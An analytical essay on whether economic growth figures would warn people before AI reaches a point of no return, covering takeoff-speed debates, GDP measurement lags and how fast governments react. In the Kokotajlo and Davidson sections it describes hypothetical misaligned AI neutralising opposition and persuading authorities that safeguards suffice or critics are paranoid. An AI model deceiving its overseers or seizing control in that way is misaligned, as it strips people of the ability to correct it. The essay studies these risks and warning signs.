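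The forecast of little economic warning therefore rests on two claims, that institutions are slow to adopt AI and that the step from useful AI to dangerous AI is short. Yudkowsky's case for the danger needs only the second, along with his claim that the AI's goals will conflict with ours. Faster adoption could give people an earlier warning, but it wouldn't remove the threshold at which AI becomes dangerous or make the AI's goals safer.

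### Points of no return that come before growth

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that the point of no return could easily come before economic growth speeds up, even in a gradual takeoff. AI's abilities would cause both, but the two might require different abilities, and each would follow after its own delay. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why both the abilities and the delays should match.

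In symbols, the length of the economic warning is

W = (P + p) − (G + a)

Here G is the date when AI can first speed up economic growth, and a is the adoption lag before it does. P is the date when AI first has the abilities that could bring about a point of no return, and p is the time from then until that point is reached. If W is negative, the point of no return comes before the speedup in growth.

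Suppose that AI able to speed up growth appears in year 0 and takes five years to spread, while AI able to end human control appears in year 3 and takes one year to do it. Then W = (3 + 1) − (0 + 5) = −1, so people pass the point of no return a year before growth accelerates. If institutions cut the adoption lag to two years, W rises to 2 and people get two years of economic warning. But if the dangerous abilities appear in year −2, two years before the economically useful ones, and again need one year, then W = −1 − a, where a is the adoption lag in years. W is then negative even if adoption is instant.

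Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the dangerous abilities might come first or work faster:

- **Cost.** New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction, but it couldn't replace ordinary workers until it became cheaper than they are.
- **Time to build.** Speeding up the world economy may mean designing new products and robots, testing them, building factories, and competing with established firms. Political campaigns and wars are often over sooner.
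- **Weak opposition.** An unaligned AI might only have to persuade the authorities that its safety scheme had worked and that its critics were paranoid. Many respected people would probably be saying so already.
- **Secrecy.** In a cold war between superpowers, governments might hoard the best AI instead of selling it. Growth could accelerate, but doesn't, because nobody else can use the technology.

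Slow institutions explain only part of this list. Faster regulators would shorten some of the delays in building factories and entering markets, but they wouldn't make an expensive AI cheap. A government that hoards AI for military reasons does so by choice rather than because its institutions are slow.

### The conquest examples

Kokotajlo cites the European conquest of much of the world as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and Kokotajlo puts the real acceleration in growth at around 1850. In his view, much of the world had passed its point of no return at least a century before anyone could have seen it in the growth figures.

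Some of these conquests began with small forces. According to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 Spanish soldiers. Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops at the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, but he also had between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, whom the Spanish later betrayed. Smallpox had killed many people on all sides and thrown the region into chaos.

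These examples support the claim that power can change hands without a rise in output, since conquest mostly moves wealth from one owner to another, which doesn't by itself raise world output. The examples are much weaker evidence about AI. European domination took about two centuries, and the conquerors depended on disease and on allies with their own reasons to fight. People in the conquered societies could also see the foreign soldiers, so they had some warning even without economic signs. Kokotajlo himself advises against relying heavily on the analogy.

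### Two scenarios that separate growth from warning

Kokotajlo also describes two imaginary takeoffs in which growth figures would mislead people in opposite ways.

In the first scenario, new technology takes several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. By the time developers build an AI that could cause a point of no return, weaker systems are already very profitable and everyone is alarmed. People have had smaller accidents to learn from, and several developers have different systems. The dangerous AI neutralises its opposition before economic growth accelerates. Growth then jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent, without a period near 30 percent in between. This would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though people had plenty of warning from sources other than economic growth.

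In the second, a government joins with a leading technology company and takes over the country's major computing centres. Together they build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It is poor at handling objects but good at science and at predicting people. It soon neutralises its opposition, perhaps by convincing the government that existing safeguards are enough. It is still too expensive to transform the economy quickly, and it needs time to get more computing power and overcome the restrictions on it. World output therefore doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, but the years of growth come after people have lost their chance to act.

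The first scenario also limits what we can conclude from Yudkowsky's argument about bureaucracy. Slow adoption can keep AI's effects out of the growth figures, but regulators could still read test results, watch research progress and investigate accidents. Losing the economic signal would put them in serious trouble only if they had refused to act on any other evidence.

Kokotajlo claims only that the timing of the point of no return is loosely connected to when growth accelerates, and the two scenarios are enough to show that. He accepts that the point of no return could come before growth accelerates, but might also arrive just as it does, or years later.

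### Regulation as a brake on growth

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* describes a case in which rules block almost all of AI's economic effects until a misaligned system suddenly disempowers humanity. The adoption lag is very long for weak systems, which can't be deployed without permission, and very short for a system strong enough to overpower its regulators. Davidson presents this as the extreme version of a more ordinary pattern, in which more advanced AI faces shorter delays. He also warns that economic signs of dangerous capabilities may appear only long after developers have built them.

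Physical limits would cause some of the delay. In Davidson's growth model, an unlimited supply of machine thinking raises output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of buildings and equipment stay fixed. A fourfold rise is still two doublings, so this limit wouldn't by itself keep AI's effects from showing up in economic statistics. Something close to Davidson's extreme case requires rules that hold almost everywhere for as long as AI takes to go from useful to dangerous.

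*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether regulation could prevent explosive growth, defined as a year in which world output rises at least 30 percent above its previous peak. It considers three kinds of restriction. Governments could limit or tax the largest training runs, require human supervision of AI in certain work, such as in courts and hospitals, or use intellectual property law to keep data from developers.

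They take the possibility of lasting restrictions seriously. Training the most capable systems takes a lot of computing power, which makes developers easier to find and regulate, and a visible AI disaster could frighten governments into action. But they think restrictions would be hard to sustain because countries would fear falling behind militarily, the economic gains would be far larger than those from any other recent invention, and better software would steadily reduce the computing power developers need.

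The third pressure would weaken even a well-enforced limit. Suppose governments restrict training runs above 10^27 operations. Erdil and Besiroglu cite one estimate, from computer vision, that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every 16 months, and another that it halves every 9 months. After five years, a developer could match the restricted system with about a thirteenth of the computation at the slower rate, or about a hundredth at the faster one. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring more people.

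As a historical comparison, they cite England's bans on the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, which lasted from the 1780s to the 1840s. Smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. They also expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control has achieved some coordination but has not stopped more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. They conclude that regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth.

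The British example is evidence about copying lag more than adoption lag, because England wanted to stop foreigners from copying its machines but was happy for its own factories to use them. It provides little evidence about whether a country can keep a technology out of its own hospitals.

The arguments also concern different timescales. Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether regulation could hold growth near its historical rate for several decades, and they accept that it may delay AI's economic impact. Yudkowsky's argument and Davidson's extreme case require a delay only slightly longer than the time between useful AI and dangerous AI. If that time is three years, rules that delay large economic effects for five years before collapsing would prevent those effects from serving as a warning.

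### Whether old rules would survive rapid growth

Another reply is that a country may keep its restrictions on AI when its economy grows by 2 percent a year, but drop them when AI could raise growth to 20 percent. Suppose one country keeps AI out and grows at 2 percent, while its neighbour allows AI and grows at 3 percent. If their economies start the same size, the neighbour's is only about 5 percent larger after five years, and voters might never notice. If the neighbour grows at 20 percent instead, its economy is about 2.25 times as large as the cautious country's after five years. The cautious country would then face enormous pressure to change its rules, especially if the neighbour were a military rival.

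This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it assumes that some country has already grown at 20 percent for several years. Yudkowsky claims that danger arrives before that can happen. The argument also depends on at least one government going first, and Yudkowsky doubts that even this is safe to assume. He points out that the whole developed world rejects open borders, despite what he regards as huge economic gains, and that regulators in different countries very consistently make the same mistakes.

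Christiano can answer that AI doesn't have to begin in the regulated parts of the economy. Growth could start with chips, data centres and software, and the profits would give companies the money and the motive to press for change elsewhere. Whether they would succeed in time depends, again, on how long AI remains useful without being dangerous.

If governments did drop old rules, they might drop some useful restrictions too. A government afraid of losing half its relative wealth would want to drop a pointless permit requirement, but it would also feel pressure to drop a slow safety test. Rapid growth could therefore be a clear economic warning while making people less willing to act on it.

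### The 2021 expectations in 2026

Five years later, we can check some of what the participants expected.

Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, would quickly reach revenue of less than $10 million a year and then double annually. That implies at most about $320 million in 2026. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (Fortune, December 2026) put OpenAI's total annualised revenue at about $50 billion. If coding tools brought in only 1 percent of that, they would earn $500 million, which is more than Christiano's guess implies. He was right that AI revenue would keep growing, but he underestimated how much.

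*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter but still had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. This fits Christiano's expectation that investors would fund much of the expansion in the hope of future profit.

Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). At that rate, its annual revenue would be more than $460 billion. The trillions that Christiano expected no longer look far-fetched, although he was talking about research spending, not sales. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that AI revenues and investment in the trillions sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

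Nvidia's sales are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view than they first appear. He told Shulman in the follow-up conversation that massive use of AI chips was quite plausible on his view, because profitable uses could stay at the edges of the economy without speeding up the production of most goods. Nvidia's annual sales would be less than half a percent of world output, so they don't rule out that possibility. But because his view is compatible with both weak and strong chip sales, neither would support it.

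Christiano was clearly wrong about Nvidia's profits. He said that Nvidia was selling its chips at about ten times their cost and couldn't keep doing so, because competitors would catch up. Xinhua reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter, about 56 percent of revenue. Competitors have not eroded that margin despite five years of growing demand. Christiano's wider argument relies on heavy investment to close large leads. Nvidia's lead in chips doesn't prove that an AI developer could keep a similar lead, but it shows that money alone can take a long time to produce an equal rival.

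Self-driving cars are a more direct test of the claim about bureaucracy. Yudkowsky thought the company whose AI ended the world would also be able to build a true self-driving car, and that regulators would have approved it a few years later. Christiano thought such cars would probably be in wide use by then. Waymo now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). So some jurisdictions have allowed the technology, as Christiano and Shulman expected. Even at an assumed $20 a ride, though, Waymo would earn only about $520 million a year, far too little to affect world output.

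Regulators have also continued to limit where the cars can go. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California was responding to actual mistakes, so this isn't purely a case of bureaucracy blocking a finished product. According to Waymo's own analysis, which Fortune also reported, its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A car can be safer than people on average and still fail in ways regulators won't accept, and it is hard to say how much of the slow expansion is due to the cars and how much to the rules.

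Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found one forecast on which their odds differed. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano, after some revision, gave 8 percent. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold. Yudkowsky's odds had made this result about twice as likely as Christiano's had. But Christiano had also given an AI only a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem, and both systems failed on it. He had thought that an AI that won gold would probably not solve all six, as one would expect if systems moved through the human range instead of jumping past it.

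The central disagreement remains unresolved. World output has not doubled in four years or grown by 10 percent in one, but neither side predicted that it would have by now. Their forecasts differ only over whether such growth will happen before an AI can take control. As Astral Codex Ten notes, steady progress is consistent with both views until the point when Yudkowsky expects everyone to die.

Shulman suggested an earlier test to Yudkowsky, one that doesn't depend on how quickly people adopt AI. Shulman would count it as evidence for Yudkowsky's view if a single discovery, rather than more spending by developers, made AI's performance in programming or advanced mathematics suddenly break from its trend. Yudkowsky agreed that such a break was much more likely on his own view than on Christiano's, but he didn't predict one within three years.

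## What GDP figures can reveal, and how late

Christiano expects people to get a warning from growth figures, but its usefulness depends on how early they could recognise a takeoff in those figures. Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could come before growth accelerates. Even if growth accelerates first, statisticians need time to measure the acceleration, and officials need time to distinguish it from an ordinary boom.

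### The delay before publication

The third quarter of 2026 ended on 30 September. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, published its first estimate of growth on 29 October, an annualised 3.4 percent. On 25 November, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the figure to 4.3 percent. An annualised rate is the growth that a full year at the quarter's pace would bring. Output rose 1.1 percent over the three months, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026).

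A surge in output that began on 1 July would have appeared 120 days later, in the first estimate of third-quarter GDP. A surge that began in the last week of September would hardly have affected that quarter's total, so it would have shown up only in the fourth-quarter figures, which normally come out about a month after the quarter ends.

The first estimate is also rough, because the BEA publishes it before all the source data have arrived. The BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026), a page of recent releases, shows that the growth estimate for the last quarter of 2025 fell from 1.4 percent in February to 0.7 percent in March and 0.5 percent in April. For the second quarter of 2026, the BEA reported 1.5 percent twice before raising the figure to 2.2 percent.

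Economists shorten the wait with nowcasts, which estimate GDP growth in the current quarter from data that arrive during it. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports that on 25 November the Atlanta Federal Reserve's GDPNow model already put fourth-quarter growth at 2.9 percent. A nowcast removes much of the delay, but it still omits whatever GDP omits.

### What spending on AI adds to GDP

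GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on an American data centre, including $60 million on imported chips. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $60 million, and GDP rises by $40 million. Statisticians subtract imports because the investment figure includes the chips, which were made abroad.

Something like this happened in the third quarter. Brown's *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (2026) reported that business investment rose at an annualised rate of nearly 13 percent, with computers and related technology leading the spending on equipment. Trade took 3.3 percentage points off growth. Imported chips explain only part of that, since exports also fell and Americans import much else. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton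 described the net contribution of AI investment as "more modest" because imports offset some of it. He also found that the big difference from the previous quarter came from inventories, which are goods that firms have produced but not yet sold, so AI did not account for the whole acceleration.

A narrower measure, which leaves out trade, inventories and government spending, rose at a 5.8 percent rate. It counts imported chips in full, so it better reflects how much Americans are spending on AI. World output also avoids the problem of subtracting imports, because one country's imports are another's exports and they cancel out. But calculating that total means waiting for many statistical offices instead of one.

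None of these measures is strong evidence of what AI can do. A data centre costs the same whether the AI trained there turns out to be brilliant or disappointing. A developer might also find a much better training method for chips it already owns, and capability would then jump without new investment. Heavy spending is evidence that investors expect AI to be valuable, but they could be overestimating or underestimating its value.

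### A two-sector example

Suppose AI makes up 1 percent of an economy's output and doubles every year, while everything else grows at 2 percent. If total output starts at 100, the next five years look like this:

| Year | AI output | Other output | Total growth | AI's share at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 101.0 | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 103.0 | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 8 | 105.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |
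| 4 | 16 | 107.2 | 8.9% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 32 | 109.3 | 14.7% | 22.6% |

Total growth in percent is 2 + 98s, where s is AI's share of output at the start of the year. The AI sector doubles every year, so total growth accelerates only because that sector becomes a larger part of the economy.

An official who watched only total growth would see nothing odd in the first two years. American growth has averaged 3.1 percent since 1947, according to Econbrowser. In year 1, AI's growth would lift the total by about one percentage point, roughly as much as the BEA added to its third-quarter estimate between October and November. Growth of nearly 6 percent in year 3 would attract attention, but the United States grew by about that much in 2021 as it recovered from the pandemic. Growth of 9 percent in year 4, with no slump to recover from, would be very hard to explain as an ordinary boom, but by then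 the AI sector would be 16 times its original size.

The components of GDP would be more informative than the total. In an ordinary boom, firms hire more people, so hours worked rise along with output. In this example, output per hour rises instead, and the AI sector supplies about a third of all growth in year 1, half in year 2 and two thirds in year 3. A careful observer might therefore become suspicious by the end of year 2, when the sector has grown fourfold, but couldn't be sure, because many young industries double a couple of times while small and then slow down.

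The delay in publication matters more when AI grows faster. Suppose the AI sector made up 1 percent of output on 1 July and doubled every month. Annualised growth for the third quarter would be about 15 percent, which is clearly abnormal. But officials would first see that figure on 29 October, when the sector was already about 15 times as large as on 1 July and nearly twice as large as at the end of September.

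*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy in the same way to criticise Christiano's definition. It argues that even if AI advances gradually, it may have little effect on total output until it is about to transform the economy. A reply to the post calculates the timing, assuming that AI can replace people perfectly and that its output triples every year. Total output then first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the preceding four years, AI's output grows from almost nothing to the human level, which, with some growth in human output, is enough to double the total. The four-year doubling therefore finishes just before the one-year doubling begins.

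More generally, if AI's output multiplies by k each year and other output stays flat, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI's output is 1/(k − 2) of other output. With k = 4, it begins when AI's output is half of other output. By then total output has risen by only about 50 percent in four years, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition. With k = 2, as in the table, total output never doubles within a single year.

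The reply adds that people and AI will probably produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, which would make the economic effects appear sooner. Its writer still gives a 40 to 50 percent chance that the one-year doubling comes first, mostly in scenarios close to the boundary. Whether officials get years of warning from the economy could therefore depend on whether AI's output grows threefold or fourfold a year, a difference they could easily miss while the sector was small.

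### How falling prices hide growth

The table assumes that the price of AI stays the same. In practice, statisticians have to decide how much of a change in spending comes from prices and how much from quantities, and revising that split can change the growth rate. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed the November revision to AI investment, software and consumer spending. According to IANS, however, the BEA said that the software part came mainly from revised data on producer prices. The new data implied that firms had got more software for their money, even if they had not spent more than the BEA first thought. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) also announced a new composite price index for consumer software that would better match the products people buy.

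When one good becomes much cheaper, measured GDP growth depends heavily on which prices are used. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, Wentworth (2021) imagines an economy that produces three units of apples and three of brass, all at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and brass production rises to 15 units, while the price and output of apples stay the same.

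- At the old prices, output rises from $6 to $18, which is growth of 200 percent.
- At the new prices, output rises from $3.30 to $4.50, which is growth of 36 percent.

Both answers are correct, but the second gives brass much less weight because brass has become cheap. Since 1996 the BEA has used a "chained" method. It takes the geometric mean of the two answers, here about 102 percent, and repeats the calculation for each new period with updated prices.

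The same thing could happen to AI. Suppose the quantity of AI doubles each year while its price halves, so that it stays at 1 percent of spending. With chaining, AI adds only about 0.7 percentage points to growth each year. In the two-sector example, total measured growth would stay at about 2.7 percent for all five years, even though people would be using 32 times as much AI at the end. A nowcast or a faster statistical office would not reveal an acceleration, because measured growth would be constant.

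Wentworth concludes that smooth GDP curves reveal almost nothing about whether an AI takeoff would be smooth. After a huge jump in AI, statisticians would value past output at the new prices, so whatever AI had not made cheap would dominate the curve. He points out that American output has grown only about sixfold since 1960, although today's consumer electronics would have been extremely expensive then, if anyone could have made them at all.

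This is a strong objection to using long GDP curves to predict AI progress, but a weaker one to watching GDP during a takeoff. Wentworth acknowledges that, under chaining, a surge in one sector raises measured growth for a few years, until the sector's prices have fallen far enough to shrink its weight. A few years might be enough warning. The key factor is whether spending on AI rises as a share of the economy, as it does in the table, or stays flat because prices fall as fast as quantities rise.

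Philip Trammell (2026) thinks the problem could persist even if machines did all the work. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* starts from the rule that real growth is an average of the growth rates of individual goods, weighted by their shares of spending. In one example, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5 percent a year. String quartets are then invented, and their output grows by only 1 percent a year. As food becomes plentiful, people spend a growing share of their money on music, and measured growth falls towards 1 percent, even though everyone has as much food as before and the music as well.

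In a more extreme model, each good in turn becomes free and unlimited, but by then people have moved their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. Production of every individual good explodes while measured growth remains constant. Digital books partly illustrate this. Anyone can have as many copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so readers spend their money on new books. Machines that could make everything we have today might also invent many new things, and if production of those grew slowly, GDP would grow slowly too.

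Trammell presents this as a possibility but also takes the opposite case seriously. If robots can build everything, including more robots, output can grow as fast as they reproduce. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so he regards growth millions of times faster than today's as a natural central case for a fully automated world. But he gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, will keep growth within ten times its current rate. Overall, he puts even odds on growth never exceeding that rate.

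Ten times today's growth would be about 30 percent a year, which no government could overlook. Trammell also accepts that GDP tracks prosperity well within a country over short periods, when the range of goods changes little. His objection is therefore strongest if a takeoff brings decades' worth of new products within a few years.

Even if GDP measured prosperity perfectly, it would be a poor measure of danger. Giving cheap goods a low weight makes economic sense, since the thousandth hour of machine thinking is usually worth less to a buyer than the first. But an AI that can break into computer systems is at least as dangerous after its price falls by 90 percent, and probably more so, because many more people can afford to run it.

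### Quicker indicators

*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* discusses which figures would have shown computers replacing typists. GDP didn't show it, but a count of typing jobs might have. Similarly, officials who want to know about AI could measure AI directly.

Revenue is the easiest measure to start with, because investors already demand the figures. OpenAI's annualised revenue is about a twentieth of 1 percent of world output. It could double four times and still be below 1 percent, so company accounts would reveal rapid growth years before GDP did. According to the reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, the biggest question is probably how much revenue AI earns before it becomes transformative. If that revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars, a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition is very likely. However, revenue has the same weakness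 as GDP when prices fall, and it misses both free AI use and any system that a developer keeps for its own research. A company that thought its newest model could speed up AI research might well decide not to sell it, and its accounts would then look normal at the most important moment.

Computing capacity is harder to hide. Large data centres take a long time to build and use a lot of electricity, so outsiders can often estimate capacity before developers have trained anything on the new chips. Trammell suggests energy use as an index of how fast a civilisation is consuming its physical resources. But Forethought estimates that better algorithms and improvements made after training together contribute more to AI progress each year than the growth in physical computation, so an inspector who counted chips would miss the larger factor. The inspector also couldn't tell from a chip count whether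 a data centre was being used to answer customers' questions or to train a more capable successor.

The share of AI research that AI does is the measure closest to what the fast-takeoff argument is about, but it is hard to interpret. Suppose AI completes its share of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then runs twice as fast when AI does half the work, 10 times as fast when it does 90 percent, and 100 times as fast when it does 99 percent. A rise from 90 to 99 percent, which looks small on a chart, therefore speeds up research far more than a rise from zero to 50 percent.

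There is no agreed way to measure AI's share of the work, either. AI might write nearly all of a laboratory's code while progress still depended on slow experiments and on people's judgement about which to run. Officials can estimate computing capacity from outside, but they would need developers to disclose AI's share of the work. The length of the whole development cycle would again be a useful check.

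Each of these indicators misses different things, so it makes sense to follow several. For example, if a developer's revenue is flat while its computing capacity and research pace rise sharply, the company may be using its best systems only internally.

### Whether the delay matters if governments don't wait

The delay in GDP adds to people's reaction lag only if they wait for GDP before they act. A legislature could make that mistake in advance by passing AI restrictions that take effect only once annual GDP growth exceeds 10 percent. In the two-sector example with stable prices, the restrictions would take effect after year 5, when the AI sector had grown 32-fold. If the trigger were AI reaching 5 percent of output, they would take effect during year 3, when the sector was between four and eight times its original size. A trigger based on tests of what AI systems can do wouldn't have to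 wait for any economic effect.

Growth figures may still help persuade many voters and legislators who distrust a laboratory's test results, because they would accept that something unusual was happening if the economy grew by 9 percent. If a majority will act only on such evidence, waiting for it could use up most of the warning window. That delay would come from their standard of proof, though, and publishing the figures faster would do little to shorten it. If the BEA had published its third-quarter estimate on 1 October instead of 29 October, officials would have gained four weeks, during which an AI sector that doubles every year grows by about 5 percent.

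## How fast governments and companies react

A government that didn't wait for GDP figures would still need time to settle on a response and carry it out. Even among measures aimed at AI, that time has ranged from about a day to more than five years. Yet fast-takeoff arguments often treat it as a constant, which would mean that people couldn't keep up if AI sped up enough.

### Cultural lag and the pacing problem

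In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that inventions usually change material conditions first and laws, customs and organisations catch up later, a delay he called "cultural lag". One of his main examples was factory accidents. By about 1870 machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers, but courts still applied rules that had suited small workshops, and an injured worker usually had to prove that the employer was at fault. Most states passed workers' compensation laws, which pay without proof of fault, only after 1910. Ogburn later suggested that lags would pile up as inventions came faster.

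His example also suggests that the length of a lag isn't fixed. Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884, and Britain passed a compensation law in 1897. American workers waited longer, though their factories used much the same machines, partly because of courts and politics. New York's highest court struck down the state's compulsory compensation law in 1911, and supporters had to amend the state constitution before they could pass another.

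Legal scholars call the modern form of this lag the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant, who co-edited a 2011 book on it, argued that legislators write many statutes as if technology will not change. A 1986 American privacy law, for instance, gave weaker protection to emails stored for more than 180 days, because hardly anyone then left important messages on a provider's computers for that long. He also argued that the bodies responsible for updating the law had become slower. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the federal workplace safety agency had taken more than seven years on average to issue a new standard, and 19 years in the slowest case.

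David Collingridge described a related difficulty in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, the technology is hard to change. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Faster legislatures would only partly escape this dilemma, since they would still have to wait for the evidence.

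In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, likens political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. He points out that in only four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

### The compressed century

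Forethought describes a thought experiment in which all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 arrive in the ten years after 1925, and the Cuban Missile Crisis is shortened from 13 days to 31 hours. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and people would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929. If social change had sped up equally, the Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and governments would have founded the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union in less than eight months.

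Forethought's conclusion that decisions would get worse depends on technology speeding up tenfold while the people making the decisions do not. That assumption is fair for reading a briefing, because nobody can read ten times as fast. It is less obviously fair for passing a law, because a bill spends most of its time in parliament waiting for meetings, negotiations and votes, and officials can change a schedule much more easily than they can speed up their own thinking.

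The historical comparison also mixes ordinary and emergency decisions. Governments took years to negotiate many of the institutions founded after 1945, partly because nothing forced them to finish sooner. We can't tell from their usual pace how fast they would have negotiated under pressure.

### What keeps decisions slow

Governments and companies spend some of their reaction time deliberating. When Kennedy's advisers first met about the Soviet missiles in Cuba, on 16 October 1962, most leaned towards an air strike. By 22 October, after secret debate, Kennedy had chosen a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a chance to back down.

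Getting people to agree to a law usually takes longer than working out what it should say. Any important EU law needs the support of the European Parliament and a large majority of the 27 national governments. An American bill has to pass both chambers of Congress, and most need 60 of the 100 Senate votes to get past a determined minority. A well-organised industry or a few doubtful members can hold up a bill at any of these stages.

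People who object to a decision can go to court. In November 2021 the US workplace safety agency used an emergency power to require vaccination or weekly testing at large employers, and the Supreme Court blocked the rule ten weeks later. Officials who expect a lawsuit also work more slowly beforehand, because they have to assemble reasons and evidence that a judge will accept.

Elections interrupt all of this work, because a new government has to appoint people and may drop its predecessor's plans. But an approaching election can also hurry legislators. The EU's negotiators wanted to finish the AI Act before the European elections of June 2024, and they reached a deal in December 2023 after more than 30 hours of talks.

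None of these steps is physically necessary, and governments skip some of them in emergencies. When they do, fewer people check the decision before it takes effect. For example, a cabinet with the power to ban any AI system overnight could ban one because it disliked the company that made it.

### Ordinary law: the EU AI Act

The European Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal had no rules specifically for general-purpose models, the type of AI behind chatbots. National governments agreed on their negotiating position on 6 December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Parliament agreed on its position in June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later. The Commission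 gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026.

The EU AI Act took about 63 months to go from proposal to enforcement. Negotiators needed about 32 months to reach a deal, and the final votes and publication took another 8. The last 24 months, more than a third of the total, were a transition period that legislators deliberately included to give companies and regulators time to prepare. They allowed only six months for the practices they banned outright, such as some kinds of social scoring.

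The total time also doesn't show how quickly EU lawmakers responded to a surprise. They agreed on rules for general-purpose models just over a year after ChatGPT appeared, because they were already negotiating a suitable bill. If they had started from nothing in December 2022, the Commission would first have had to draft a proposal. It had published the original proposal 14 months after its white paper.

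The Act gives the Commission a quicker way to make some later changes. A general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk", and faces stricter duties, if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The Commission can change this number without a new law unless the Parliament or the national governments object within three months, or six if they ask for an extension. Even with the extension, this takes about a tenth of the time the original law took, but it is still slow compared with monthly improvements in AI.

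In November 2025, after the EU's AI Act had become law, the European Commission proposed postponing its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring and education, partly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. Passing the Act faster wouldn't have solved this problem, because engineers would still have needed time to write the standards.

### Emergencies: vaccines and relief money

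The Covid-19 pandemic showed how much faster the same kinds of institution can move. Authorities in Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019, and Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Two days later, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first Covid vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11 December 2020, 11 months after the genome was published. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

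The FDA's formal review took three weeks from Pfizer's application on 20 November. British regulators authorised the same vaccine nine days before the FDA did. Forethought notes that a key FDA meeting came almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because the agency must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. That rule may have caused several days' delay even though more than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid.

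Testing took most of the 11 months, however. The FDA asked for an average of at least two months of safety data after volunteers' last dose, and more staff or fewer meetings could not have shortened that wait. Most of the decisions that made a fast response possible predated Covid. Scientists had worked on related coronaviruses for years, and in 2004 Congress had given the FDA broad power to authorise medicines in emergencies.

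Congress moved even faster with economic relief. Senators introduced the main relief bill, the CARES Act, on 19 March 2020. The Senate passed it 96 to 0 on 25 March, and President Trump signed it two days later. At about $2.2 trillion, it was one of the largest spending measures in American history. The tax authority began making payments into people's bank accounts around 11 April, using details that many had supplied with their tax returns. People whose details it lacked often waited weeks longer for a cheque.

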